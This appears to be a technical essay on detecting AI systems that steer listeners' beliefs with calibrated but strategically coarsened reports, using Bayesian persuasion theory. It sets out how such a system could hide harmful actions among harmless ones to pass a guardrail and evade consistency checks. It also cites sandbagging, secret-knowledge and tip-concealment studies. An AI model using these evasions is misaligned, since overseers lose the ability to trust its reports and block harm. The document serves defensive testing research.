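The prosecutor's best plan reports four in seven innocent defendants as innocent. Once he has the results of an investigation, he would rather report those defendants as guilty too. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume he can't, because the law makes him report what he found. Economists call this ability to bind oneself to a rule in advance "commitment".

A prosecutor who wasn't committed to a reporting rule would say "guilty" every time. A judge who understood this would ignore him, keep her belief in guilt at 0.3 and acquit everyone. Her average belief would still be 0.3, so the test would detect nothing. If she instead kept raising her belief to 0.5 whenever he said "guilty", her average would rise to 0.5 and the test would detect it. The test can therefore detect a departure from the rule only while listeners go on trusting the system.

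Often the persuader doesn't need commitment, because it can show evidence that it can't fake. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the prosecutor keep results to himself would not change the outcome, as long as the judge could see which investigation he had chosen and verify anything he disclosed. If he disclosed nothing, she would assume the results were the worst possible for his case.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) goes further by letting the sender choose its experiments in private. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys if she is at least 75% sure it is good. With full commitment, the company could make a sale in two thirds of cases. Now suppose it runs trials in secret. It can always run one, and after each trial there is a 50% chance that it can run another. It designs a trial that good products always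 pass and bad ones pass 20% of the time, repeats it as often as it can, and shows the customer a single pass if it gets one.

A bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time. A customer who allows for hidden trials and sees a pass puts the probability that the product is good at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3) = 75%, and she buys. The company makes a sale in two thirds of cases, just as it would with commitment. A customer who took the pass at face value would put the probability at 83%, and her average belief would rise from 0.5 to 0.56.

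Arieli and Stewart show that this works whenever the sender can always run at least one experiment and the listener can reasonably respond to unexpected evidence in a way the sender likes no better than the planned outcome. The second condition always holds for a sender that wants the same action whatever the truth, like the prosecutor. They also note that the listener's beliefs average to the prior in every equilibrium of their model, so a martingale test would find nothing even when the sender gets less than its full payoff.

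If the facts come in degrees, a persuader may not need hidden trials either. Suppose the prosecutor knows the truth, can't commit to a rule, and can make any statement that is true. With only two states he can't match the 60% conviction rate, because the only vague statement is "the defendant is innocent or guilty", and if it led to a conviction he would make it about everyone. Titova (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, shows that the prosecutor can get 60% if guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70% guilty. He says "at least 40% guilty" whenever that is true. Half of the people he says it about are above 70%, so the judge convicts them all. He can't say it about anyone below 40%, because it would be false.

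Titova and Zhang show more generally that a sender without commitment can do as well as one with commitment if some best plan assigns an action to each state without randomising, and never leaves the sender worse off than revealing that state would. The cases an AI system judges usually differ in many details, which makes such a plan easier to find.

Commitment can also be partial. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) consider a sender who has a small chance of secretly changing the result afterwards. They find that a very small chance usually leaves the sender almost as well off as full commitment. In the prosecutor's case, even a 10% chance would leave him just as well off. He would report "guilty" every time he could change the result, so he would design the investigation to incriminate 36.5% of innocent defendants instead of 3/7 (42.9%). The share of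 innocent defendants reported as guilty would still be 0.9 × 36.5% + 10% = 42.9%. The judge's belief that a defendant reported as guilty is guilty would still be 0.5, and she would still convict 60% of all defendants.

The exceptions involve ties. Lipnowski and colleagues imagine a judge who is indifferent between a life sentence and the death penalty, and a prosecutor who would rather see an acquittal than an execution. The same investigation could then be very good or very bad for the prosecutor, depending on which sentence the judge chose.

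### Whether a trained policy counts as commitment

A trained AI system with fixed weights applies one rule to every case, much as a school applies one grading policy to all its students. Kamenica argues that a school can count as committed even if it knows every student's ability before it sets the policy, as long as employers know how it assigns grades. For an AI system that reports calibrated probabilities, trust in its calibration can replace knowledge of its rule.

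However, fixed weights don't determine whether the system follows the persuader's rule. If the system chose each report separately to serve its goal, it would rate every action just under 0.2, because each approval helps it. All 1,000 actions would get through, and 30% of them would be harmful. The average estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, so the martingale test would detect the drift, and the reports would no longer be calibrated. To avoid this, the persuader has to give up about 125 harmful actions that it could have gotten approved.

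Training could teach a system to accept that loss. If developers penalise miscalibrated forecasts, a system with a goal does better by following the persuader's rule than by rating everything at 0.2. A system that expected to need its operators' trust later would have a similar reason for restraint. In economic models of reputation, which Arieli and Stewart review, a sender with a reputation to protect can sometimes get roughly the committed payoff even when its messages can't be verified. A developer who trains only for calibration might therefore remove the crude strategy but not the persuader's.

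### When the system and the listener have different priors

Under the martingale property, a listener expects their own beliefs not to change on average. A system that starts from a different prior can still expect to shift those beliefs on average.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects the project to bring, and he and the politician disagree about what that benefit is likely to be.

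| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The politician expects a benefit of 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7. She thinks he is too optimistic, so she expects that a pilot study revealing the exact benefit would lower his effort. Instead she runs one that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His expectation falls to 1.5 if it is, and rises to (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)/0.6 = 1.83 if it isn't.

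The listener thinks the chances of these results are 40% and 60%, so he expects his estimate to end up at 1.7, where it started. The sender thinks they are 10% and 90%, so she expects his estimate to end up at 1.8. Alonso and Câmara show that when the listener's action equals the value he expects and there are at least three possible values, a sender can gain from some experiment for almost every pair of priors.

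With only two states, a sender has less freedom. Kartik and colleagues prove that each side expects information to move the other's belief towards its own prior, and more informative signals to move it further. If the judge's prior for guilt is 0.3 and the system's is 0.6, the system expects information to raise the judge's belief towards 0.6.

| Signal | Average belief the judge expects to reach | Average the system expects her to reach |
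|---|---|---|
| Silence in every case | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The prosecutor's signal | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Full disclosure | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A system with a prior below 0.3 would have no signal that it expected to raise her belief on average.

A tester who counts cases measures neither of these expectations. The result depends on the true rate, as it did for the doctor who moved to a new clinic. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the judge's average stays at 0.3 under every signal, whatever the system's goal. If 60% are guilty, her average moves to the figure in the right-hand column, and the test fails.

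That failure reflects the judge's mistaken prior, and it is larger when the system is honest. An 80% chance of detecting the drift takes about 21 cases under full disclosure and about 47 under the prosecutor's signal. When listeners have the wrong base rate, a tester who ranked systems by the size of the drift would rate the persuader better than the honest system.

A wrong prior also lets a system raise a listener's average belief with true messages alone, which it can't do when the prior is right. Suppose the judge assumes that 30% of defendants are guilty in both the north and the south, but the true rate is 40% in the north and 20% in the south, with equal numbers of cases. If the system discloses whether each northern defendant is guilty and discloses nothing about southern ones, her average belief is 0.4 in the north and 0.3 in the south, or 0.35 overall. The test can detect this increase,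 but a laboratory that happened to work only in the north would cause it too.

### More than one listener

A tester who records several people's beliefs about the same claims can check whether those beliefs could all have come from true, calibrated messages. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and two listeners each end up assigning probability 0.9 to half of the claims and 0.1 to the other half. Each listener's probabilities average 0.5, so each passes the martingale test when tested alone.

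If both listeners' beliefs are calibrated, 450 of the 500 claims that the first listener puts at 0.9 are true, and only 50 of the claims that the second listener puts at 0.1 are true. The second listener must therefore also put at least 400 of those 450 true claims at 0.9. By the same argument, at least 400 false claims must be at 0.1 for both listeners, so they agree on at least 80% of claims. In their work on joint beliefs, Arieli and colleagues give the general rule for this symmetric case: listeners who end at r or 1 − r, for r above a half, must agree on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of claims.

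For other patterns, let A be any set of beliefs for the first listener and B any set for the second. Then

P(first in A, second not in B) ≥ P(true, first in A) − P(true, second in B)

The right-hand side is the number of true claims in A minus the number of true claims in B, and the extra true claims in A must lie outside B. If the beliefs are calibrated, the tester can calculate both terms by adding up the beliefs, without knowing which claims are true. Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera showed in 1995 that, with two listeners and two states, true messages can produce any joint pattern that satisfies this condition and its mirror image for all choices of A and B.

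With three listeners, checking each pair isn't enough. Arieli and colleagues describe a middleman who knows everyone's beliefs and trades tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. Each listener trades at a price equal to their own belief, so if the beliefs are calibrated, everyone, including the middleman, breaks even on average. If some trading plan would guarantee him an average profit, the beliefs can't all have come from true messages. Three listeners whose beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 pass every pairwise check, but a middleman who sold tickets to anyone with a belief above 2/3 and bought them from anyone with a belief below 1/3 would make at least 1/9 per claim on average.

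These checks add power against some systems. A system that told each user what that user wanted to hear, regardless of the truth, could leave the two listeners in the first example agreeing only half of the time. A tester would then know that some of the messages were miscalibrated, without knowing whether any claim was true.

A persuader passes all of these checks because its messages are true and calibrated. The simplest way is to send everyone the same message, but private messages can achieve more. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each votes to convict if they think the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty, and the persuader sends these messages.

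| Defendants | Judges who hear "guilty" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 300 guilty | All three | Convicted |
| 450 innocent | Two of the three, in rotation | Convicted |
| 250 innocent | None | Acquitted |

Each judge hears "guilty" about the 300 guilty defendants and 300 innocent ones, so they put the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Each judge's beliefs have the same distribution as the single judge's, yet the majority now convicts 75% of defendants instead of 60%. The judges disagree about 450 defendants, but true messages can also cause disagreement. If the judges shared their messages before voting, the persuader could get at most 60% of defendants convicted.

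A persuader might even want its listeners to disagree. Arieli and colleagues study a sender who tries to drive two listeners' beliefs apart. In one of their solutions, for a claim with a prior of 0.5, both listeners end up at 2/3 when the claim is true. When it is false, one listener, chosen at random, learns that it is false, and the other ends up at 2/3. Their beliefs therefore differ by 2/3 on the half of claims that are false, even though the sender knows whether each claim is true and each listener's beliefs are calibrated.

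| Assumption | What happens when it fails | Does the test regain power? |
|---|---|---|
| The listener knows the signal | A listener who misreads words or silence drifts, from 0.3 to 0.51 in the first example | Yes, unless the system gives a calibrated number for every question |
| The numbers are calibrated given all that the listener knows | Beliefs drift in opposite directions in different groups of cases | Yes, for a tester who checks the groups separately, until the system calibrates within each one |
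| The system keeps to its rule | Rational listeners discount its messages, and it may gain less | Only if listeners go on trusting messages that are no longer calibrated |
| The listener's prior matches the true rate | Information pulls beliefs towards the true rate | The test fails more often, but honest systems can fail by more than persuaders |
| There is only one listener | Joint beliefs must meet extra conditions | Only against miscalibrated messages; a persuader meets the conditions and can gain more |

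## Tests in which the tester decides what is revealed

Testing one listener fails against a persuader because the persuader chooses what the listener learns, and testing several at once fails for the same reason. A tester can instead choose some of what the listeners learn.

### Fixed questions and fixed times

In the simplest design, before the system answers anything, the tester writes down which questions it will face, what evidence it will see and when it must report, or leaves these choices to a random draw. The system must give a number every time, and the tester records any refusal as data.

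Drawing the cases at random stops a system from steering beliefs by choosing which cases to reveal. The system that disclosed the truth only about northern defendants, who are more often guilty, raised the judge's average belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.35. If it has to disclose the truth about defendants drawn at random from both regions, her average returns to 0.3.

If the length of a test is fixed in advance, the tester can't choose a convenient moment to stop. For example, the prosecutor who ends each hearing once the judge's belief passes 0.5 or drops below 0.05 needs about 16 answers on average, with witnesses whose answers point the right way 60% of the time. A tester who always stops after 17 answers gets a very different result from the same kind of witness.

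| | Prosecutor decides when to stop | Always 17 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average belief | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Defendants convicted | 48% | 26% |
| Correct verdicts | 79% | 83% |

The martingale test detects nothing in either column, but comparing the two columns reveals a difference in convictions. If the tester lets the system choose when to stop in a random half of the hearings and fixes the length of the others, about 72 hearings of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. An honest investigator who stopped early to save time could also change the conviction rate, so the tester would still have to ask why the system stopped when it did.

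Recording refusals helps readers interpret silence. In the previous section, a system knew the truth about 80% of defendants and spoke only when it knew someone was guilty. A tester who later learns the facts will find that 7.9% of the defendants the system declined to discuss were guilty. Once the tester publishes that rate, the judge knows how likely a defendant is to be guilty when the system is silent.

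Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on Scientist AI, recommends a stricter rule under which operators treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. He accepts that his predictor might withhold information, but argues that with enough data and computing power it would not assert a falsehood with high confidence. Under this rule, a persuader whose goal is to get actions approved gains nothing by refusing to answer, but one whose goal is to block them could do so by refusing.

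For uncertain events, Bengio would ask a true-or-false question about the probability, such as whether the Bayesian posterior for some harm lies between 0.9 and 0.95. A persuader that knows an action is harmful can coarsen its information without lying, by putting the action in a group where 20% of actions are harmful. But it would have to lie to claim that all of its information supports a probability of 0.2. The tester still can't see that information, so the question works only if training has made the system honest about it.

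A fixed schedule controls whether and when the system reports, but not how much each number reveals. For example, suppose a tester waits exactly one hour and then asks the employer who delays the email beep by 42 minutes for the probability that an email has arrived. He can answer 1 if one came more than 42 minutes ago, which happens 26% of the time, and 0.5 otherwise. His answers are calibrated and average 0.63, the true chance of an email within an hour. A tester who audited how often he gives each answer would find nothing wrong either. Xiao Lin and Ce Liu study this kind of audit as a constraint under the name "credible persuasion."

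Fixing the evidence also fails if the system can gather more of its own. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and show only some of the results. The sender can't get the full persuasion payoff in any equilibrium if the listener is unsure enough about how many extra experiments are possible and the sender would gain from selective disclosure after running the best public experiment. If either condition fails, the sender can sometimes still get that payoff. The extra freedom can therefore hurt a persuader whose listeners are suspicious. It is bad for the tester either way, because the tester no longer knows what evidence the reports rest on.

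### Conditional forecasts

A tester can also make the system say in advance how each piece of evidence would change its answer:

1. Ask for the probability of the claim.
2. For each piece of evidence that might come out, ask how likely each result is and how likely the claim would be given that result.
3. Pick one piece at random, reveal its result, and ask for the probability of the claim again.

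As with the medical test, the weighted average of the forecasts should equal the first answer. The answer in step 3 should equal the forecast for the result that came up. This second requirement is stricter than the martingale property. The tester has supplied the only new information, so the two numbers should match in every case, not just on average. A single set of answers can fail these requirements, whereas He and colleagues needed many questions to fit their slope.

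Suppose a system's best analysis is that a proposed action has a 0.8 chance of being harmful. To get the action past the guardrail, the system merges it with safer actions and reports a 0.2 chance (strictly, just under). The tester has a scan that raises an alarm for 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones.

| How the system answers | Harm before the scan | Chance of an alarm | Harm if alarm | Harm if no alarm | Weighted average |
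|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all its information | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Coarsens only the first answer | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Coarsens every answer | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The test detects the system in the second row because its first answer and its later ones differ by 0.6. It does not detect the system in the third row, which answers every question as if its only information were that the action belonged to the merged group. Across that group, the scan raises an alarm 26% of the time, and 69% of the alarms are for harmful actions, so these forecasts are calibrated too.

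Consistent coarsening takes more work as the amount of evidence grows. Ten yes-or-no items have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and the system's answers have to be consistent across all of them. But an honest system does the same calculation from a different starting point. The check catches systems that coarsen carelessly, which a capable persuader has no reason to do.

Revealing evidence limits the damage even when it doesn't expose the persuader. Suppose the persuader is an AI system that knows which 300 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the tester scans every action before the system reports. The scan flags 340 actions, 270 of them harmful. The system can hide only about 17 of these harmful actions among the 70 harmless ones that were flagged. The other 660 actions include 30 harmful ones, and because their average risk is already below 0.2, the system can get them all approved.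 About 47 harmful actions get through, compared with about 175 without the scan. On the scale used earlier, where one harmful action cancels out four harmless ones, the operator does exactly as well as with the scan alone.

### How language models do on consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed checks of this kind for forecasts that nobody can grade yet, including one for Bayes' rule. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to ten checks. Their "expected evidence" check compares steps 1 and 2. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as assigning probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to two opposite outcomes. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 47% of questions from forecasting sites and 45% of questions based on news articles.

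Failing some of the checks was correlated with poor forecasting. For a check that multiplies a probability by a conditional probability, the correlation with the Brier score across models was between 0.69 and 0.92. For the expected-evidence check, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues caution that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question, and so gives no information, passes the expected-evidence check and two of the others.

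Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) separate consistency from accuracy more directly in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They took GPT-5.1 forecasts supported by web searches and tried several ways of removing contradictions between forecasts on related questions, such as probabilities for a complete set of outcomes that don't add up to 1.

| Method | Change in contradictions of this kind | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
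|---|---|---|
| A small model trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −86% | −9.3% |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set of probabilities | −100% | −2.8% |
| A language model without that training | −100% | +4.0% |

Two of the methods produced perfectly consistent forecasts, and one of those made them less accurate. A persuader could produce consistent forecasts as easily.

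Results also depend on whether the tester asks the questions in one conversation or in separate ones. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) took probabilities for related events from three models and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found such a set in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked everything in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones agree with them. Separate conversations are therefore harder for a careless persuader to pass, but they also produce many more failures in models without hidden goals.

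Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the three-step test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave language models descriptions of patients with one attribute withheld and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, the probabilities of the attribute's possible values, and the probability of the diagnosis given each value. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout were typically much less consistent than a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities. None of the language models was consistently the best.

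Older and smaller models fail because they update too little on evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' updates with those implied by the models' own stated likelihoods, over 6,460 combinations of claims and evidence. Every model moved in roughly the right direction but not far enough. In the ten models reported in detail, the log odds moved only 30% to 48% as far as the likelihoods implied. A tester could mistake this for a model hiding something. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text, and larger ones did better. Filbry and colleagues found that recent models that reason before answering came close to exact Bayesian posteriors on problems with a known solution. As honest models improve, a large failure on a conditional forecast becomes better evidence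 that something is wrong.

### Measuring how much the system reveals

Consistency checks accept a forecaster who says nothing useful, so a tester also needs to measure how informative the reports are. Under Blackwell's standard comparison, as described in *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022), signal A is more informative than signal B if the posteriors from A are a mean-preserving spread of those from B. Someone who sees A then does at least as well in every decision as someone who sees B. Full disclosure is more informative than the prosecutor's signal, which is more informative than silence.

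Many pairs of signals have no ranking. Suppose a laboratory can prove guilt for 36% of guilty defendants and learns nothing about anyone else. It reports a probability of guilt of 1 for 11% of defendants and 0.21 for the others. These reports have a variance of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.15, the same as the prosecutor's. A judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 is right about 81% of defendants with the laboratory and only 70% with the prosecutor. A judge who convicts at 0.2 prefers the prosecutor, whose evidence lets her clear 40% of defendants, while the laboratory's never changes her verdict. A single number such as the variance can show that a system reveals less than it could, but not how much this harms a particular listener.

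A tester with a benchmark for full disclosure needs very few cases. Reports have a variance of 0.21 under full disclosure and 0.06 under the prosecutor's signal. The squared distance of each report from the prior has a standard deviation of about 0.18 under full disclosure and 0.02 under the prosecutor's signal. By the power calculation used for the crude reporter, about 7 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall in variance. If the tester has to estimate the benchmark from a second system working on different cases, each system needs about 12. These figures are rough because the formula assumes larger samples.

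A more modest persuader is harder to find. Suppose the prosecutor merges only 2% of defendants, all innocent, with an equal number of guilty ones, and discloses the truth about everyone else. He gets 32% of defendants convicted, and the variance falls only to 0.20. Detecting that takes about 2,600 cases. (If the tester knew that he was certain about every defendant, a single report of 0.5 would be enough.)

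*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure to study models as persuaders. The measure is how much each message reduces uncertainty about the state, given the conversation so far. By this measure, the prosecutor reveals 0.28 bits per defendant out of a possible 0.88.

A tester might set a minimum standard instead of demanding full disclosure. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, work out how a prosecutor would respond. In their version, the judge has time for either the prosecutor's evidence or her own source, so his evidence must serve her at least as well as that source would. They show that he still needs only two posteriors. If her source would make her right 85% of the time, his best plan produces posteriors of 0 and 2/3. She then convicts 45% of defendants, a third of them wrongly. The standard halves the number of innocent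 people convicted, from 30% of all defendants to 15%, which is the most error it allows.

Giving a system more evidence is another check that needs no benchmark. Brooks and colleagues note that when a rational reader sees additional sources, its beliefs should become more dispersed while their average stays the same. With more than two sources, meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are rational. A persuader can also meet both conditions, however many sources there are. In the guardrail example, if the system's analysis improves so that it reaches certainty instead of estimates of 0.05 or 0.8, the variance of honest reports rises from 0.125 to 0.21. The variance of the persuader's reports also rises, from 0.05 to 0.07, as the check requires, even though the system hides more than before.

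### Telling ignorance from concealment

Every benchmark depends on knowing what the system could have said. Without that, a shortfall could mean ignorance as easily as concealment.

The problem disappears if the tester builds the world the questions are about. Filbry and colleagues invented fictional proteins, with eight classes and six possible experiments, and gave the models every probability needed to identify them, so the researchers could calculate exactly what the evidence supported. Gemma 4 with reasoning matched a perfect Bayesian throughout. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to write and run code to do so. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 fell far short even on the simpler version, and there is no reason to attribute that to a goal. The method could miss a goal that concerns the real world, because a system with such a goal may have no reason to hide anything about imaginary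 proteins.

On real tasks, the tester has to guess the system's abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well this works when some models hide what they can do. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which didn't know which was which, spent 160 person-hours examining transcripts, changing prompts and reading the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the two that were hiding ability, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, it got two right.

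The hiding models were hardest to catch when their makers had trained them to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. This is equivalent to consistent coarsening, in which a system behaves exactly like one that knows less. Retraining on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every hiding model, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The study had only ten models, counting those in a practice round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate a reliable detection rate.

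Other experiments look for signs that a system uses information it doesn't report. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability in one conversation and a medical decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability contained everything the model knew about the patient's condition, the decision would add no information. In all 16 combinations of model and task, it did add information. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. They warn that their method wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated system. A persuader could pass the test by basing its decisions only on the coarse probabilities it reports.

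In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Many of the methods the researchers tried helped a second model guess the secret. The most effective needed access only to the trained model's inputs and outputs, while methods that read its internal activity helped less. The second model was told what kind of secret to look for, which made its task easier than searching for an unknown goal.

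Changing what the listener already knows can separate the two explanations without measuring ability. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulated trader that acts on an inside tip and later has to tell its manager whether it had one. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because each model had the same information in both cases. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers framed the situation, and a follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

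### Paying for finer forecasts

Instead of catching a system that withholds information, a developer can penalise it. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the truth is known, and it is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. The Brier score is an example. If the true belief is q and the report is r, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

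The first term on the right is uncertainty that the forecaster can't avoid, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. Merging cases also incurs a penalty, because a single number can't equal several different beliefs. Choosing a report is a decision, so Blackwell's result implies that a forecaster with a more informative signal does at least as well under every proper scoring rule.

A system that cares only about its score will therefore reveal everything it knows. A system with another goal will weigh that goal against its score. For every 100 defendants, full disclosure gives the prosecutor 30 convictions and no penalty. His persuasive signal gives him 60 convictions, but each of the 60 reports of 0.5 adds 0.25 to his penalty, for a total of 15, or half a point per extra conviction.

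| Value of a conviction, in penalty points | Payoff from full disclosure | Payoff from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 |

Merging one innocent defendant with one guilty one always carries a penalty of half a point, so the prosecutor either discloses everything or merges as many as he can. In the guardrail example, hiding one harmful action among four harmless ones carries a penalty of 0.8 points. A developer can make the penalty larger, but can't know how large it has to be without knowing how much the system values its goal.

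Telling a model that its answers will be scored does not necessarily give it an incentive to answer accurately. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the same probabilities again, this time stating that they would grade the answers by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more.

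With a scoring rule alone, the prosecutor also loses fewer points by lying than by persuasion. Suppose the judge takes reports at face value. The prosecutor could report 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 for innocent ones, which would convict everybody. He would then lose only 0.25 points for each innocent defendant, half as many as he would lose by merging. But the judge's average belief would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, and the martingale test would detect this within a handful of cases. Adding the test to the scoring rule doubles the points he loses for each innocent person convicted and limits him to 30 such convictions per 100 defendants instead of 70.

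## Tests that change what the system has to gain

A tester can change what a persuader gains by merging cases, instead of looking for a penalty that outweighs that gain. A persuader picks its signal to suit the listener's decision, so its reports should change once the listener starts deciding differently. A system that discloses fully has no such reason to change its reports.

### Moving the threshold

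If the judge announces that she will convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.8, instead of 0.5, the prosecutor's old reports of 0.5 will no longer win convictions. His best plan is then to produce posteriors of 0 and 0.8. For these to average 0.3, the higher one must occur in 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of cases.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's higher report | 0.5 | 0.8 |
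| How often he makes it | 60% | 37.5% |
| Share of innocent defendants who get it | 42.9% | 10.7% |
| Judge's average belief | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reports under full disclosure | 1 for 30%, 0 for 70% | 1 for 30%, 0 for 70% |

The martingale test doesn't detect the prosecutor's hidden goal at either threshold, but comparing his results at the two thresholds does. He clears 40% of defendants at the lower threshold and 62.5% at the higher one. A sample of about 74 defendants at each threshold gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

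A tester who can give a system the same case twice, once at each threshold, needs far fewer cases. Raising the threshold changes the prosecutor's report on 60% of defendants. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the reports on the 300 guilty ones go from 0.5 to 0.8, and the reports on 300 innocent ones go from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0. Two cases therefore give an 84% chance of seeing at least one report change. This works only if the system doesn't remember its first answer, which is true of LawZero's Predictor. A language model's answers to identical questions also vary, so the tester would have to repeat some cases at the same threshold to learn how much variation is normal.

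Comparing reports at different thresholds helps to tell ignorance from concealment, because it doesn't require the tester to know what the system could have said. An honest laboratory with a crude test can produce the same reports as the prosecutor when the threshold is 0.5. When the threshold rises to 0.8, the laboratory still reports 0 and 0.5, because its test hasn't improved.

The tester has to choose thresholds that would change the persuader's plan. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a judge who convicts at 0.1 or 0.25 would convict everyone without any evidence. The prosecutor would reveal nothing at either threshold, so the tester would see no change.

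### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as a plug, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

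Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, it should set off to the left, which again gives it a 70% chance. A mouse that makes this switch is pursuing the cheese, whereas one with a habit of turning right would still set off to the right. The judge's threshold has the same role as the ice, since it determines what each report leads to.

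A second kind of experiment identifies what the agent wants for its own sake. The mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means. A tester could similarly tell the system that actions approved by the guardrail will run only in a simulation. If the system's reports then stopped depending on the threshold, its goal was for the actions to take effect; if not, its goal might be approval itself.

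Kenton and colleagues give four conditions under which their method will find an agent's decisions:

- The tester's model includes the outcome the agent cares about, or a step on the way to it.
- That outcome matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour.
- The experiments change which behaviour is best for the agent.
- The agent is able to respond to the change.

A judge who switches between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 fails the third condition, and a thermostat fails the fourth. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results,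 the same way, because what the system has learnt is fixed once training ends. A language model is a partial exception, since it can read about a new threshold in its instructions and answer differently without any change to its weights.

Listeners' reactions can also influence a system indirectly. A content recommender rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers fit this model to past users' clicks, it will reflect how recommendations changed those users' minds. The system would then recommend different content if people became easier to sway. A forecaster that learnt from records of how its readers acted could become sensitive to their thresholds in the same way, even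 if nobody had told it those thresholds.

### Which data an optimal persuader could have produced

A tester who does not know a system's goal can still ask whether any goal would explain its behaviour. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, answers this for an analyst who knows a listener's prior and payoffs and has recorded how often the listener takes each action in each state. These records may cover several menus (lists of available actions). The data fit an optimal persuader if and only if they meet two conditions.

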